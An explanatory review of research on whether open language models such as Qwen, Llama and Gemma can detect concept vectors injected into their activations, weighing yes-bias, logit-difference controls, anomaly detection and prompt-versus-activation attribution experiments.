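Replacing the stored user message changed what Llama said about its own answer. A separate question is whether a model can report that someone altered its stored record. Lindsey's detection test doesn't isolate this, because the steering vector stays on while the model answers. In experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, researchers apply the vector only while the model reads an earlier part of the conversation, and remove it before asking about an injection. The model then becomes more likely, sometimes much more likely, to report one. Critics object that steering makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question it would otherwise firmly answer "no". In some smaller models, this seems to explain the whole effect.

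### Injecting into an earlier message only

vgel, in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, introduced the design in 2025, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended it. (Theia Pearson-Vogel writes online as vgel.) A trial has three steps.

1. The first user message explains thought injection in nearly the same words as Lindsey's prompt. A preset reply follows, consisting only of a pair of curly brackets.
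2. While the model processes these two messages, the researcher adds the vector at layers 21 to 42 of 64, then removes it.
3. A second user message asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. The reply starts with "The answer is", and the researcher reads off the probabilities of " yes" and " no" as the next token.

The text is identical with and without the injection, so the model can't infer the injection from anything written. Any difference in the answer must come through the stored keys and values of the first two messages. Because the vector is added only while the model reads, it doesn't push directly on the output, though attention can still carry a trace of it into the reply.

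### A shift too small to notice in samples

With a "cat" vector at strength 20, the probability of " yes" rose from 0.150 to 0.522 percent. Sampled replies would be "no" more than 99 times in 100 with or without the vector, so finding the difference by sampling would take thousands of replies. Reading the probabilities takes one run with the vector and one without. In *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues argue that even a shift too small to change the answer has a cause, which may be a weak mechanism that responds to the injection.

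Such shifts are easier to compare as logit differences:

L = logit(yes) − logit(no) = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

L is zero when both answers are equally likely and strongly negative when "no" is much more likely. The table gives vgel's percentages for the "cat" vector under four versions of the first message, and the change in L calculated from them.

| First message | P(yes) without injection | P(yes) with injection | Change in L |
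|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 0.150% | 0.522% | +1.3 |
| With a document on introspection | 0.757% | 53.125% | +5.0 |
| Same document, wrong location for the injection | 3.296% | 22.266% | +2.1 |
| With filler text of the same length | 0.020% | 4.199% | +5.4 |

The document contains an argument that transformers can access their earlier internal states through the stored prompt, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. It also makes the message longer, giving the vector more tokens to act on. The filler was meant to separate these two effects. vgel concludes that length alone doesn't explain the improvement, since "yes" reached only 4 percent with filler. But the filler moved L at least as far as the document did, from a much lower starting point. For this vector, the document's content seems mainly to have made the model more likely to say yes in general.

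The document helps more in vgel and colleagues' averages over nine concepts, which rise from 0.8 to 39.9 percent with the document (+4.4 in L) and from 0.8 to 4.8 percent with filler (about +1.8). So the content probably does help, though the single "cat" comparison doesn't establish it.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then tested four descriptions of the intervention with each of six choices of document. They scored each combination by averaging the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50 percent. An accurate description with no document scored 50.1 percent. The best combination, a vague description with filler text, scored 84 percent. With the introspection document, a false description saying that someone had fine-tuned the model's weights scored 84 percent, while the accurate description scored 70 percent. With the accurate description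 and a poetic document, injections lowered the probability of "yes" from 47 to 30 percent.

The model evidently can't tell what kind of intervention took place. The vague question is also easier, since the model only has to say whether some concept "seems particularly salient". If the stored prompt has become more cat-like, cats may be salient even if the model hasn't detected any intervention. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede this, and also suggest that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a trained denial that the vague wording avoids.

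### Recovering the concept from a list

The model might be able to tell from the altered record which concept was injected, as well as whether one was. When vgel prompted the model to name the thought, the probability of "cat" never rose much above 0.5 percent at any layer, and the injection mostly boosted words such as "inject" and "thought". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and "no injection", in a new order each time, and looked at which number it favoured. A leftover tendency to say "cat" doesn't help with this task, because the answer is a digit, and the digit for each concept changes with the order of the list.

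They measured success by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the injected concept reduces uncertainty about the answer:

MI = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

H is entropy in bits. Perfectly identifying nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits, about as much as narrowing nine candidates to three. With the accurate description, the figure rose from 0.61 bits without a document to 1.05 with the introspection document.

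Identification was very uneven. Under the best prompt, the model picked "programming" on 99.9 percent of the trials where it was injected, "death" on 89 percent and "truth" on 86 percent. It never identified cats or bread, the two concepts vgel had first used to demonstrate detection. Some high scores also partly reflect the model's preference for certain answers, whatever was injected. With the accurate description and the introspection document, it answered "programming" 43 percent of the time across all nine injections. It answered "love" only 39 percent of the time when that was the injected concept, but 5 percent on average across all nine, which is stronger evidence of identification.

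Two choices make these figures look better than the model's actual answers. The researchers read the digits at layer 62, before the output, and removed the "no injection" option before calculating. A model could therefore favour the right concept among the nine and still answer that there was no injection. Lederman and Mahowald argue that readouts like this show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. Still, representational distortion requires later computation to use the altered record as information, and choosing the right digit from a shuffled list is a fairly clear case of that.

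### A signal that fades in the last layers

The reading at layer 62 uses the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation directly into word scores, skipping the remaining layers. Under injection, the probability of "yes" starts to rise at about layer 48, well after the last steered layer. With the introspection document, it approaches 100 percent around layers 58 to 62, then drops sharply in the last two or three layers. Mutual information follows a similar pattern. The model can therefore output "no" even though its activations pointed to "yes" a few layers earlier.

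Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call this capacity latent, and suspect that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found a possible counterpart in Gemma-3-27B. Some of its features promote "no" by default, and an injection suppresses them through features in earlier layers. When the researchers removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false positives from 0 to 7.3 percent. Nobody has tested whether the same mechanism produces the late drop in Qwen.

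The drop may instead occur because the last two layers correct a general excess of "yes" and remove some accurate reports along with it. vgel found that "yes" also rose somewhat in the later layers without any injection, and that the last two layers lowered it in every condition. A model that says "yes" more often isn't necessarily detecting more injections. The version of Gemma without chat training claimed an injection on 42 percent of trials without one and on about the same share of trials with one. vgel also warns that the logit lens can mislead, because intermediate activations are not in the form that the final conversion is designed for.

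### Weakening any firm "no"

If steering makes a model more likely to say yes to everything, a "yes" about injected thoughts means little. *Introspection or confusion?*, a 2025 LessWrong post by Victor Godet, raised this objection. Godet added a vector for capital letters at the last token of the prompt and asked either "Do you detect an injected thought?" or "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" As the steering grew stronger in Mistral-Small (22 billion parameters), L rose in much the same way for both questions, and both showed the same pattern across layers. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved similarly.

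Godet's explanation is that L averages about zero over unrelated questions, so a disturbance tends to raise a very negative L. L happened to cross zero first on the detection question. At a strength of about 6, Mistral answered yes to the question about an injected thought and no to the one about a false sum, which would look like detection to anyone who recorded only the answers. A commenter repeated the test on Gemma 2 with vectors made by Lindsey's method. The results for the two questions separated clearly for "sandwich" but not for "water".

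Godet steered the model right before its answer. vgel's design doesn't, but *Detecting the Disturbance* suggests that this may not be enough to avoid the yes-bias. That study applied the vector to only one sentence of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and left the answer unsteered. With the strongest vector at the first layer, L rose by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. From layer 8 upward both were slightly negative on average, so the shared effect doesn't always favour "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) draws the same conclusion, but from the same model and the same grid of settings, so it adds little independent support.

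### Why answer rates and logit differences can disagree

Lindsey's control seems to answer the objection, because Claude Opus 4.1 did not say yes more often to 20 unrelated questions under steering. But that control counted answers, and a count can miss a large shift in L. Suppose a model leans toward "no" on the detection question (L = −3) and is certain of "no" on a factual one (L = −12). Steering might add the same amount to both, or it might shrink both by half:

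| Question | No steering | Steering adds 4 | Steering halves L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | −3 (4.7% yes) | +1 (73% yes) | −1.5 (18% yes) |
| Factual | −12 (0.0006% yes) | −8 (0.03% yes) | −6 (0.25% yes) |

If steering adds 4, a researcher who samples 100 answers to each question will see about 73 yeses to the first and almost certainly none to the second. The control question will seem unaffected, even though steering shifted both questions by the same amount.

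Comparing logit differences fixes this case but fails when steering halves L. The detection question then moves by 1.5 and the factual one by 6, so detection seems to be 4.5 logits worse than the control, even though steering halved L for both. A fair control question needs to start from about the same L as the detection question, and "Is the Earth flat?" usually doesn't.

vgel's own control also looks different when measured in L. With the introspection document in place, the "cat" vector raised the probability of "yes" on factual questions from 0.001 to 0.005 percent, which vgel describes as no significant shift. That is a rise of about 1.6 in L, though rounding means it could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.4. The original shift from 0.150 to 0.522 percent was only 1.3, so by itself it is poor evidence of detection. The shift of 5.0 with the document is stronger evidence because it exceeds the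 control by about three logits under the same prompt.

### Fourteen open models

*Introspection or entropy?*, by Agastya Sridharan, applied the logit comparison to 14 models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. The vector stayed on during the answer. The score for each model was

score = (change in L on the detection question) − (change in L on factual questions)

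A model that detects injections should score well above zero. The mean score was +0.013, with a 95 percent interval from −0.138 to +0.163, but some models scored far from zero. Qwen-1.7B scored +4.14 and Llama-3B +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B −2.83. The interval is too narrow to describe models in general, because these four scores would give an interval of about ±1 even if the other ten models had scored exactly zero. It was presumably calculated across individual concepts or settings rather than across models.

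We can therefore infer little about any one model from the mean near zero, and the negative scores may be an artefact of the starting points. In Qwen-32B, which seems to be a different model from the Coder version that vgel used, L started at −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual ones. Injection raised it by 0.72 and 3.55 respectively, or 30 and 40 percent of the way to zero. Most of the difference between the two shifts comes from the firmer initial "no" on the factual questions.

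Sridharan's second test named a concept in the question, for example "Did you detect an injected thought about oceans?", and injected either that concept or a very different one, such as "masquerades". No model answered yes significantly more readily when the injected concept matched the named one. This is good evidence that these yes answers don't depend on the concept. Sridharan also takes this to mean that the models fail Lindsey's internality and metacognition criteria, but the test doesn't support that conclusion. The prompt says that the researcher may have injected "oceans", so a model that detected only that something was wrong could reasonably answer yes. Lederman and Mahowald report such content-independent detection in large open models.

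The third test reversed the questions. The detection question became "Was this a control trial (no injection)?", and the factual ones had obvious yes answers, such as "Is the Earth round?" A general bias toward "yes" should strengthen those answers, whereas shrinkage of the gap between yes and no should weaken them. On average, factual answers moved toward "no" in Qwen-8B, Qwen-235B and Gemma-27B but toward "yes" in Gemma-1B and Mistral-123B. Injection made Qwen-14B more inclined to say that the trial was a control. Sridharan found a clearer pattern by plotting each question against its starting point. Large gaps between yes and no shrank, whichever answer the model had favoured. "Yes-bias" is therefore a misleading name for much of the effect, which looks like a bias toward yes because researchers mostly ask questions whose answer is no.

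### The replies, model by model

vgel answered in the comments that Sridharan had run a different experiment. A vector that stays on during the answer adds noise, and it can also make the model name the concept without having detected anything. Sridharan calls this second effect concept leakage and relies on it to explain correct names. It can't explain the list test in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where the vector was off and the answer was a digit.

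vgel replied to Godet that the confusion doesn't occur in this model at strength 20, and that strengths can't be compared across models. At strength 500, the model did say yes to control questions about half the time. The reply is right about the answers, though the logits for the factual questions shifted a little.

A better argument for vgel is that shrinkage toward zero can't push an answer above 50 percent. vgel searched for better layers to steer and chose those that maximised the result for "cat". At these layers, the "cat" vector raised "yes" from 0.7 to 89 percent with the document, and the "bread" vector raised it to 73 percent, even though the layers weren't chosen for "bread". The steered model also no longer talked about cats or bread when asked what it was thinking about, so a stronger pull toward the topic probably doesn't explain the increase.

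Pearson-Vogel and colleagues add two more controls. Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors, so a disturbance of that size isn't enough by itself to produce the effect. They also included questions on which the model starts out unsure or is often wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, which come closest to a control that starts where the detection question does. With the accurate description, answers to the often-mistaken questions shifted by up to 25.8 points, compared with up to 39.1 for the detection question. In several other conditions, the often-mistaken questions shifted more than the detection question did.

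Injecting into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's stored prompt affects its detection answers in a way that neither noise nor shrinkage fully explains, but only under some prompts. vgel initially reported that the model could also detect "emergent misalignment", a broad turn to bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. In the later paper, that intervention mostly shifted answers to ambiguous control questions more than answers to the detection question, and the researchers no longer count it as detection.

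Two larger models, each tested with three sets of vectors, passed some versions of the test. Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6 percent with the accurate description and the introspection document, a score that requires an average "yes" probability of at least 77 percent after injection. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 75.2 percent to 37.9 percent, because it made the model say yes on 97 percent of trials without an injection.

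In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small, a "yes" to the standard question is not evidence of detection. The injection still leaves a usable trace in Llama-3.1-8B, which can often identify which of ten sentences was altered. A general push toward "yes" can't produce the right number. Zou and colleagues built their test with ten labelled positions for the same reason.

The evidence against a yes-bias is stronger for Gemma-3-27B, though part of it again consists of answer rates. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that injections never turned a correct "no" into "yes" on 100 factual questions, but the logits could still have shifted toward "yes". Macar and colleagues steered with the difference between two concept vectors and then with its opposite. Among pairs of concepts that the model detected well, both directions triggered detection in 23.3 percent of cases. A single direction that promotes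 "yes" can't explain this result, because its opposite would promote "no", but shrinkage could, since it doesn't depend on direction.

The yes-bias objection hasn't been ruled out for Claude Opus 4.1. Lindsey's controls rule out a bias strong enough to change answers to the 20 questions. But steering could have shifted L equally on every question and changed only the answer to the detection question, because only there was L close enough to zero. Requiring the model to name the concept doesn't rule this out, because the vector was on during the reply and could have supplied the name. Anthropic could test this by publishing the yes and no logits for both kinds of question, or by repeating the experiment with the vector applied only to an earlier message.

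## Telling an altered prompt from altered activations

Even if a steered model answers "yes" because of the injection and not because of a general drift toward "yes", it may have detected only that something is unusual, not that its activations have changed. The factual questions in *Introspection or entropy?* can't distinguish these possibilities, because a model that detects anomalies of any kind would still answer "no" when asked whether the Earth is flat. A better control is an unusual trial without an injection.

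Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added such a trial in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by telling models, in the prompt, to be obsessed with a concept. Some open models often called this an injected thought. When the researchers also offered "prompt manipulation" as an answer, the models still couldn't reliably say whether their prompt or their activations had been altered.

### The obsession prompt

In the added condition, the user's message opens with a line such as "You are obsessed with sushi. Everything you want to say somehow relates to sushi." It then explains thought injection and ends with "Trial 1: What do you detect?" These trials use no vector. The appendix lists 18 of the opening lines. Some order the model to mention the concept in every response, and others are closer to slogans, such as "sushi is life".

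In the two-choice version, Singh and colleagues told the model that the researcher would inject a thought on half of the trials. The model had to begin its answer with a number that stood for "injected" or "not injected". In the three-choice version, they told the model that a third of the trials had an injection, a third had a prompt altered to make the model talk about a certain word, and a third had neither. In both versions, they also asked the model to name the concept. They wrote each version as a plain instruction and as a short conversation, and varied the order of the options.

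They made vectors for 32 concepts, including sushi, Zurich and patience. For each vector, they took the activation at the concept's name in a request to say something about it, then subtracted the average over all 32 concepts. On steered trials, they added the vector at every token of "Trial 1: What do you detect?" but not during the reply, because steering the reply made the text unintelligible. With Gemma-3-27B they steered the reply too, as Lindsey had done with Claude, because steering only the prompt had no effect on how the model answered neutral requests.

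To find a good setting for Llama-3.1-70B, Singh and colleagues tested ten layers and five strengths, with 500 trials for each of the 50 combinations. They then reran the best combination with 250 trials for each of 32 concepts, or 8,000 in all, and ran the obsession prompts 500 times per concept. The new trials remove most of the inflation from picking the best result of a sweep, which is an advantage over Lindsey's figures. With 8,000 trials, the standard error is well under one percentage point. However, detection rates differed widely between concepts, so the results depend heavily on which 32 they chose.

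### Why normal and steered trials are not enough

If every trial is either normal or steered, "my state is unusual" and "my activations were altered" are either both true or both false on each trial. A model that responds only to being in an unusual state will score as well as one that responds to altered activations, however many trials the researcher runs. An obsession trial can distinguish them, because its text should put the model in an unusual state without anyone altering its activations. Requiring the model to name the concept doesn't help, since the obsession prompt names it too.

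The third option then makes it possible to distinguish several abilities. With equal numbers of each kind of trial, we should expect roughly this:

| What the model can do | Normal trial | Altered prompt | Altered activations | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the source | "Normal" | "Prompt" | "Activations" | 100% |
| Notice only that something is odd | "Normal" | Guesses "prompt" or "activations" | Guesses in the same way | 67% |
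| Neither | Some mix of answers | The same mix | The same mix | 33% |

The 67 percent doesn't depend on how the model guesses. If it always guesses "activations", it gets every steered trial right and every obsession trial wrong.

### What the models answered

| Model | Two choices | Three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Very few false positives on normal trials, with frequent detection | Near chance, with too many answers of "activations" |
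| Qwen3-32B | Very few false positives on normal trials, with some detection | Strong preference for "normal" |
| Gemma-3-27B | Largely the same pattern, but only in the conversational wording | Doesn't reliably separate the two interventions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Few false positives and some detection, but less clearly than the 70B model | Guesses on both kinds of altered trial |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reports an injection | Fails |

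Qwen2.5-72B therefore failed the easier test, and it is doubtful that Llama-3.1-8B passed it. Both models also failed the harder test, but this adds little, because a model has to detect an injection before it can explain what it detected.

The two-choice results for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B weaken the usual interpretation most. Both models also labelled obsession trials as injections. No vector was present on those trials, so the yes-bias described in the previous section can't be the cause. Singh and colleagues remark that if the two-choice test measured introspection, Llama-3.1-70B would have substantially more of it than the Claude model Lindsey tested. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Lindsey also required the model to name the right concept, but it does show that a high detection rate may be weak evidence of introspection.

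Singh and colleagues conclude that a generic sensitivity to irregularity fully explains the pattern. The three-choice results fit this explanation less well. A model that detects only irregularity should still identify normal trials and get about two thirds of its answers right, but Llama-3.1-70B scored near chance. Qwen3-32B detected injections when it had two options but mostly answered "normal" when it had three, although the injections were no less irregular. The third option seems to have disrupted detection itself. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some models may simply favour one option regardless of what happened.

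Llama-3.1-70B provides better support under the conversational wording. It attributed steered trials to an altered prompt about as often as to altered activations, as we would expect from a model that can detect a change but not identify what changed. This also fits an earlier result from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, in which a Qwen model detected injections more readily when the prompt wrongly described them as changes to its weights.

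The experiment shows fairly convincingly that these models can't report the source of a disturbance when asked. It is weaker evidence that they have a general anomaly detector, because the results change so much when the wording changes or an option is added.

### Whether the two interventions are a fair match

An order to mention sushi in every response gives the model a reason to answer "injected" when there are only two choices. The model is supposed to name a concept only if it reports an injection, so answering "not injected" would leave it no natural way to mention sushi. A false report could therefore come from following the order rather than from any sense that something is wrong. The two-choice question is also slightly ambiguous, because its wording about a thought put into the model's "mind" could loosely cover an instruction to think about sushi constantly.

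Neither problem explains why the model confuses the two interventions when it has three choices. It can name sushi whether it picks an altered prompt or altered activations, and the prompt describes the two separately.

A model could identify an altered prompt by reading the obsession line at the start of the message. If something seemed odd on a trial without that line, the model could infer an injection by elimination. A model that passed might therefore have combined ordinary reading with a crude sense that something was off.

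The asymmetry should have made the test easier, so the failures are more surprising. The failures may reflect how the models had to answer as much as what they can detect. The reply had to start with the number, so the models couldn't first write that the message opened with a strange demand about sushi. Models that reason before answering might well do better on the obsession trials.

Llama-3.1-70B gave the most correct answers when the vector was added at layer 2 of 80, at strength 2, with either number of options. Activations that early still mainly represent the identity of their token, and the vectors came from activations on the concept's own name. Adding one there is probably close to mixing the word "sushi" into each word of the question. If so, these "internal" interventions were about as similar to changing the text as an intervention on activations can be, whereas Lindsey's worked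 best about two thirds of the way through the network.

The search included layers up to 79, and none of them produced more correct answers, so there is no sign that a later injection is easier to tell from text. The choice of layer also can't affect the obsession trials, which have no vector, so Llama would have called some obsession prompts injections whatever layer the researchers had chosen.

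Singh and colleagues also doubt whether a model could in general distinguish an altered prompt from altered activations, since some prompt would probably produce a state similar to the steered one. The theorem of Mishra and colleagues suggests that the information needed to tell them apart is almost always available, because no text produces exactly the steered state. A model may not have any mechanism that uses this information, but Singh and colleagues think it could probably be trained to do so.

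### What failure in open models says about Claude

Singh and colleagues did not test Claude, and their five models date from 2024 and 2025. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may matter for this ability. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when post-trained models answered in their assistant persona, and they conclude that post-training largely elicits it. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* suggests that the character Anthropic gives Claude makes introspection possible in a way that Llama's assistant character does not, though it acknowledges that a failed replication can't prove this. The smaller Llama-3.1-70B did detect injections, if by a looser standard, which counts slightly against this explanation.

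A failure in Llama or Qwen is therefore only modest evidence that Claude would fail. But the objection to the two-choice design applies fully to Claude, because it concerns what the test can show, regardless of how any model performs. Claude's production models gave no false positives in 100 control trials, but those trials used ordinary prompts, so they don't measure how often Claude would call a strange instruction an injected thought.

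The copying test doesn't fill this gap, because Claude never had to say whether the text or the thought had changed. The picture experiments of Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues come closer. Gemma-3-27B occasionally succeeded in them, which suggests that a model can sometimes tell the sources apart even if it fails Singh and colleagues' test. Pictures may help because the input is easy to distinguish from the topic of a thought, whereas both kinds of intervention in the three-choice test push the model toward the same word.

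### Privileged access

Singh and colleagues require two things of a test for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that nobody could pass the test using only the model's input. The steering experiments satisfy this by construction. Let t be the text and let z be 1 if the researcher injects a vector and 0 if not. The activation is then

h = f(t) + zαv

where f(t) is what the text alone produces. If the text is the same on both kinds of trial and z is random, the text carries no information about z, but the activation does. An outsider who sees only the prompt can do no better than guess.

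Other tests of self-knowledge fail this requirement. One that Singh and colleagues re-examined appears to test whether a model can observe its own beliefs. The prompt contradicted something the model knew, for example by asserting that George Auriol worked in London when the model's own answer was Paris. The model saw examples labelled by how dominant each answer was in its activations, and had to predict the labels for new cases.

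On a balanced version of the test, where always giving the same answer scores 33 percent, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 47 percent for its own answer and 39 percent for the claimed one. Simple classifiers that saw only the initial vectors for the names in the question scored 49 to 50 percent and 51 to 54 percent, respectively, perhaps because the labels reflect how common the names are. The model may have introspected, but its score is not evidence that it did, since the names alone were enough to do at least as well.

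In the same line of work, adding a vector for the claimed answer changed the labels the model predicted. Singh and colleagues point out that this shows only that the altered representation affects behaviour, as nearly every representation in a model does. The same caution applies to Lindsey's condition that a report be grounded in the state it describes, because a report can depend on a state without being about it.

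### Second-order computation

The second requirement addresses that gap. A first-order representation is about something in the task, such as sushi. A second-order representation is about the first one, such as the fact that the model is currently representing sushi. Every report by a language model is computed from activations, so using them is not evidence of a second-order representation. A model that answers "injected" could be doing the same kind of classification as when it labels a film review negative.

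Singh and colleagues are inconsistent about how the three-choice test relates to introspection. In one version of their paper, they call telling an injection from a prompt a minimal requirement for second-order processing. In another, they say that a genuine monitor could represent its own states without any information about where they came from, and that a model could learn to recognise the signature of an injection without monitoring itself. On that view, identifying the source is neither necessary nor sufficient for introspection.

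The second view seems right. A person who feels agitated may not know whether coffee or bad news caused it, but they are still introspecting when they report the agitation. Likewise, a model that attributes its thoughts of sushi to an obsession prompt could be describing its state correctly and be wrong only about the cause. The three-choice test is therefore a good test of whether models know the source of a disturbance, but at most an indirect test of whether they introspect.

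Singh and colleagues draw their direct evidence from research on people, including work by Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau. Two people can be equally accurate at a task while one has a much better idea of which answers are right. Disturbing parts of the prefrontal cortex can also make people's confidence less reliable without making their answers less accurate. The equivalent in a model would be an intervention that leaves it able to use a state but unable to report it. Researchers can look for such an intervention more easily in a model than in a brain, because they can read and change every activation.

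### Whether to call it introspection

Lindsey uses a functional definition, which concerns what a report depends on and not whether the model has any experience. One of its conditions is a metacognitive representation, so Lindsey agrees with Singh and colleagues more than their conclusions suggest. They differ mainly over what behaviour can show. Lindsey treats a correct answer to a yes-or-no question as indirect evidence of such a representation. Singh and colleagues hold that no purely behavioural test can establish one, because a first-order computation could produce the same answers.

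This is hard to dispute as a claim about proof, but behavioural evidence can still make one account more likely than the other. If a model kept giving correct reports under controls that simple anomaly detection should fail, the anomaly-detection account would need more and more additions to explain the results. The two-choice test doesn't challenge that account in this way.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* sets a related requirement, that an introspecting system must represent its mental states as mental states, and not just represent the things in the world they concern. There is little reason to think a signal is about the mind in particular if it fires equally for a strange prompt and a strange activation. The essay leaves open whether introspection must be conscious, and so whether it includes "introspective blindsight", a hypothetical condition in which someone reliably guesses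 what is going on in their own mind without experiencing it.

Anthropic framed the original question as whether models can consider their own thoughts or just make up plausible answers. Anomaly detection falls between the two. If a model reports an injection because it detects something unusual, its report depends on a real disturbance and isn't made up, but the model may have no representation of a thought. Lederman and Mahowald are willing to call this introspection, arguing that leading theories in philosophy and psychology allow for an introspective mechanism that registers an anomaly without revealing its content.

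## Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald base their case for content-independent detection on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's prompt with vectors for 821 concepts, made up of Lindsey's 50 words and 771 common nouns such as "banana", "lawyer" and "sunset". At its best setting, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9 percent of trials and Llama on 31.7 percent, and neither model ever reported one when there was no vector. But Qwen named the right concept on at most 13.9 percent of trials and Llama on at most 12.9 percent.

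The models often detected that something had happened to them but usually could not identify what. Even these naming rates overstate their accuracy, because the judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had instructions to be very lenient and accepted "weather" for "lightning" and "cold" for "snow".

### Why the guess is so often "apple"

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" almost three quarters of the time. For fairly strong injections at layers 20 to 35, the share was above 85 percent. Other wrong guesses also tended to be common, concrete words.

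Part of the reason is that "apple" is Qwen's default word. When Lederman and Mahowald prompted the unsteered model to "Name a word", it gave "apple" a probability of 97 percent. A steered Qwen that has detected an injection but can't identify it may just be giving its default word because the question requires one. This can't be the whole explanation, because "apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong answer, at 21 percent, and unsteered Llama almost never gives it when prompted for a word. Macar and colleagues found a similar quirk in Gemma-3-27B, which reliably reported an injected thought about apples, with no vector present, when the question was numbered "Trial 30". Their false positive rate of zero therefore applies only to the trial numbers they used, 1 to 10.

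The timing of the guesses also suggests that Qwen detects an injection before it identifies the concept. Its wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses appeared after about 15 words when the vector was added at layer 20, and after about 43 words when it was added at layer 35. If Qwen knew the concept when it reported the injection, correct guesses should not take longer than wrong ones. More likely, the vector kept pushing the wording toward the concept until the right word came out. Qwen guessed correctly on every repetition in only nine of the 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength.

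Lederman and Mahowald compare this with a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often explain their own behaviour by whatever cause seems plausible. The comparison fits how models name what is wrong better than how they detect that something is wrong, because detection depends on what happened inside the model.

### When steering stops before the answer

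If the vector supplies the name by biasing the output, removing it before the reply should make correct names rarer without affecting detection. Lederman and Mahowald tested this in Qwen by steering only the prompt. Detection stayed about the same, but correct naming fell sharply, most of all for injections at middle and late layers, where it had been highest.

So the altered record of the prompt was enough to produce the "yes", while the correct names mostly depended on continued steering. The record may still have held information about the concept. In the list test by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, where the vector was also off during the answer, the answers carried at least 0.52 bits of information about the concept under all 24 prompts. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that an anomaly signal that carries no information about the concept could explain their model's shift toward "yes",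 but point out that it couldn't select the right number from the list.

The two results are compatible, because choosing among nine listed words is much easier than naming one unprompted. The list scores also come from probabilities inside the model, whereas Lederman and Mahowald counted what the model wrote. Even in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' data, prompts that improved detection did not reliably improve identification in the two larger models tested (correlations of 0.23 and 0.19, neither significant).

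### Whether the prompt merely seems improbable

All of this could be true without the models detecting anything about their activations. A "blood" vector shifts the model's predictions toward text about blood, but the prompt is about interpretability research, so the steered model assigns a low probability to an ordinary prompt. The prompt also mentions that a researcher may be injecting thoughts, so the model can infer that this has happened. Lederman and Mahowald call this explanation probability matching.

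The total surprise of a text is

S = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

where p is the probability the model gave each token before reading it. Steering replaces p with different probabilities. If it halved the probability of each of 30 tokens, S would rise by 30 × ln 2, or about 21, and the text as a whole would seem a billion times less likely. These numbers are made up, but they show how a slight shift in expectations could add up to strong evidence that something is wrong.

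This matters for input reports because the model's evidence would then be about the text. It would have read the words correctly, found them out of place, and reported an injected thought because that was the explanation available. If asked about the text instead, it should say that the text is strange. A strange enough text should also produce the same report without steering. If the model responds to the altered activations themselves, its report shouldn't depend on how well the text fits its expectations.

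#### Judging another model

Lederman and Mahowald first tested the explanation by showing the steered model a transcript of the usual conversation between a researcher and another model, and asking whether the other model had received an injection. The steered model has no evidence about this. But if it bases its answer on how improbable the conversation looks, it should report injections in the other model about as often as in itself.

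When the injection was roughly a quarter to a third of the way up the network, both models reported injections in themselves much more often than in the other model. At many later layers, they reported injections in the other model about as often or more often. Lederman and Mahowald initially concluded that the models had direct access to their states at the earlier layers.

They have since lost confidence in that conclusion, because the prompt about another model was also much longer. When they gave Qwen an equally long prompt with a transcript of a conversation with "yourself", reports at the early layers were just as rare. They then wrote a short prompt in which Qwen had to detect thoughts injected into a separate character called "Chat". Reports about the other party became much more common, though often still less common than Qwen's reports about itself. Some of the gap may be real,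 but prompt length accounts for much of it.

Lederman and Mahowald suspect that the reports about another model come from a bias toward answering "yes" to this kind of prompt. Another possibility is that the model detects a disturbance, but the signal doesn't indicate whose state is disturbed, so the model attributes it to whomever the question is about.

#### Putting the injected word in the conversation

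In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald changed how well the text fitted the vector. They replaced the model's first reply, a preset "Ok" in the standard prompt, with the concept word, such as "Blood." This reply is odd for an unsteered model but should be less odd for one steered toward blood.

They tested a version of the improbable-prompt explanation that also assumes a "modesty bias", which makes a model more reluctant to claim an injection in another model than in itself. Without this assumption, the explanation couldn't account for the gap in the first experiment. It makes three predictions:

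| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The odd word alone makes an unsteered model report an injection in itself | Neither model ever did |
| Unsteered models report injections in themselves more often than in another model | They never reported them in themselves, but Qwen reported them in the other model 58 percent of the time and Llama 29 percent |
| Under steering, the matching word makes a model report injections in itself less often | Reports rose by 11 to 17 points in Qwen and 8 to 13 in Llama |

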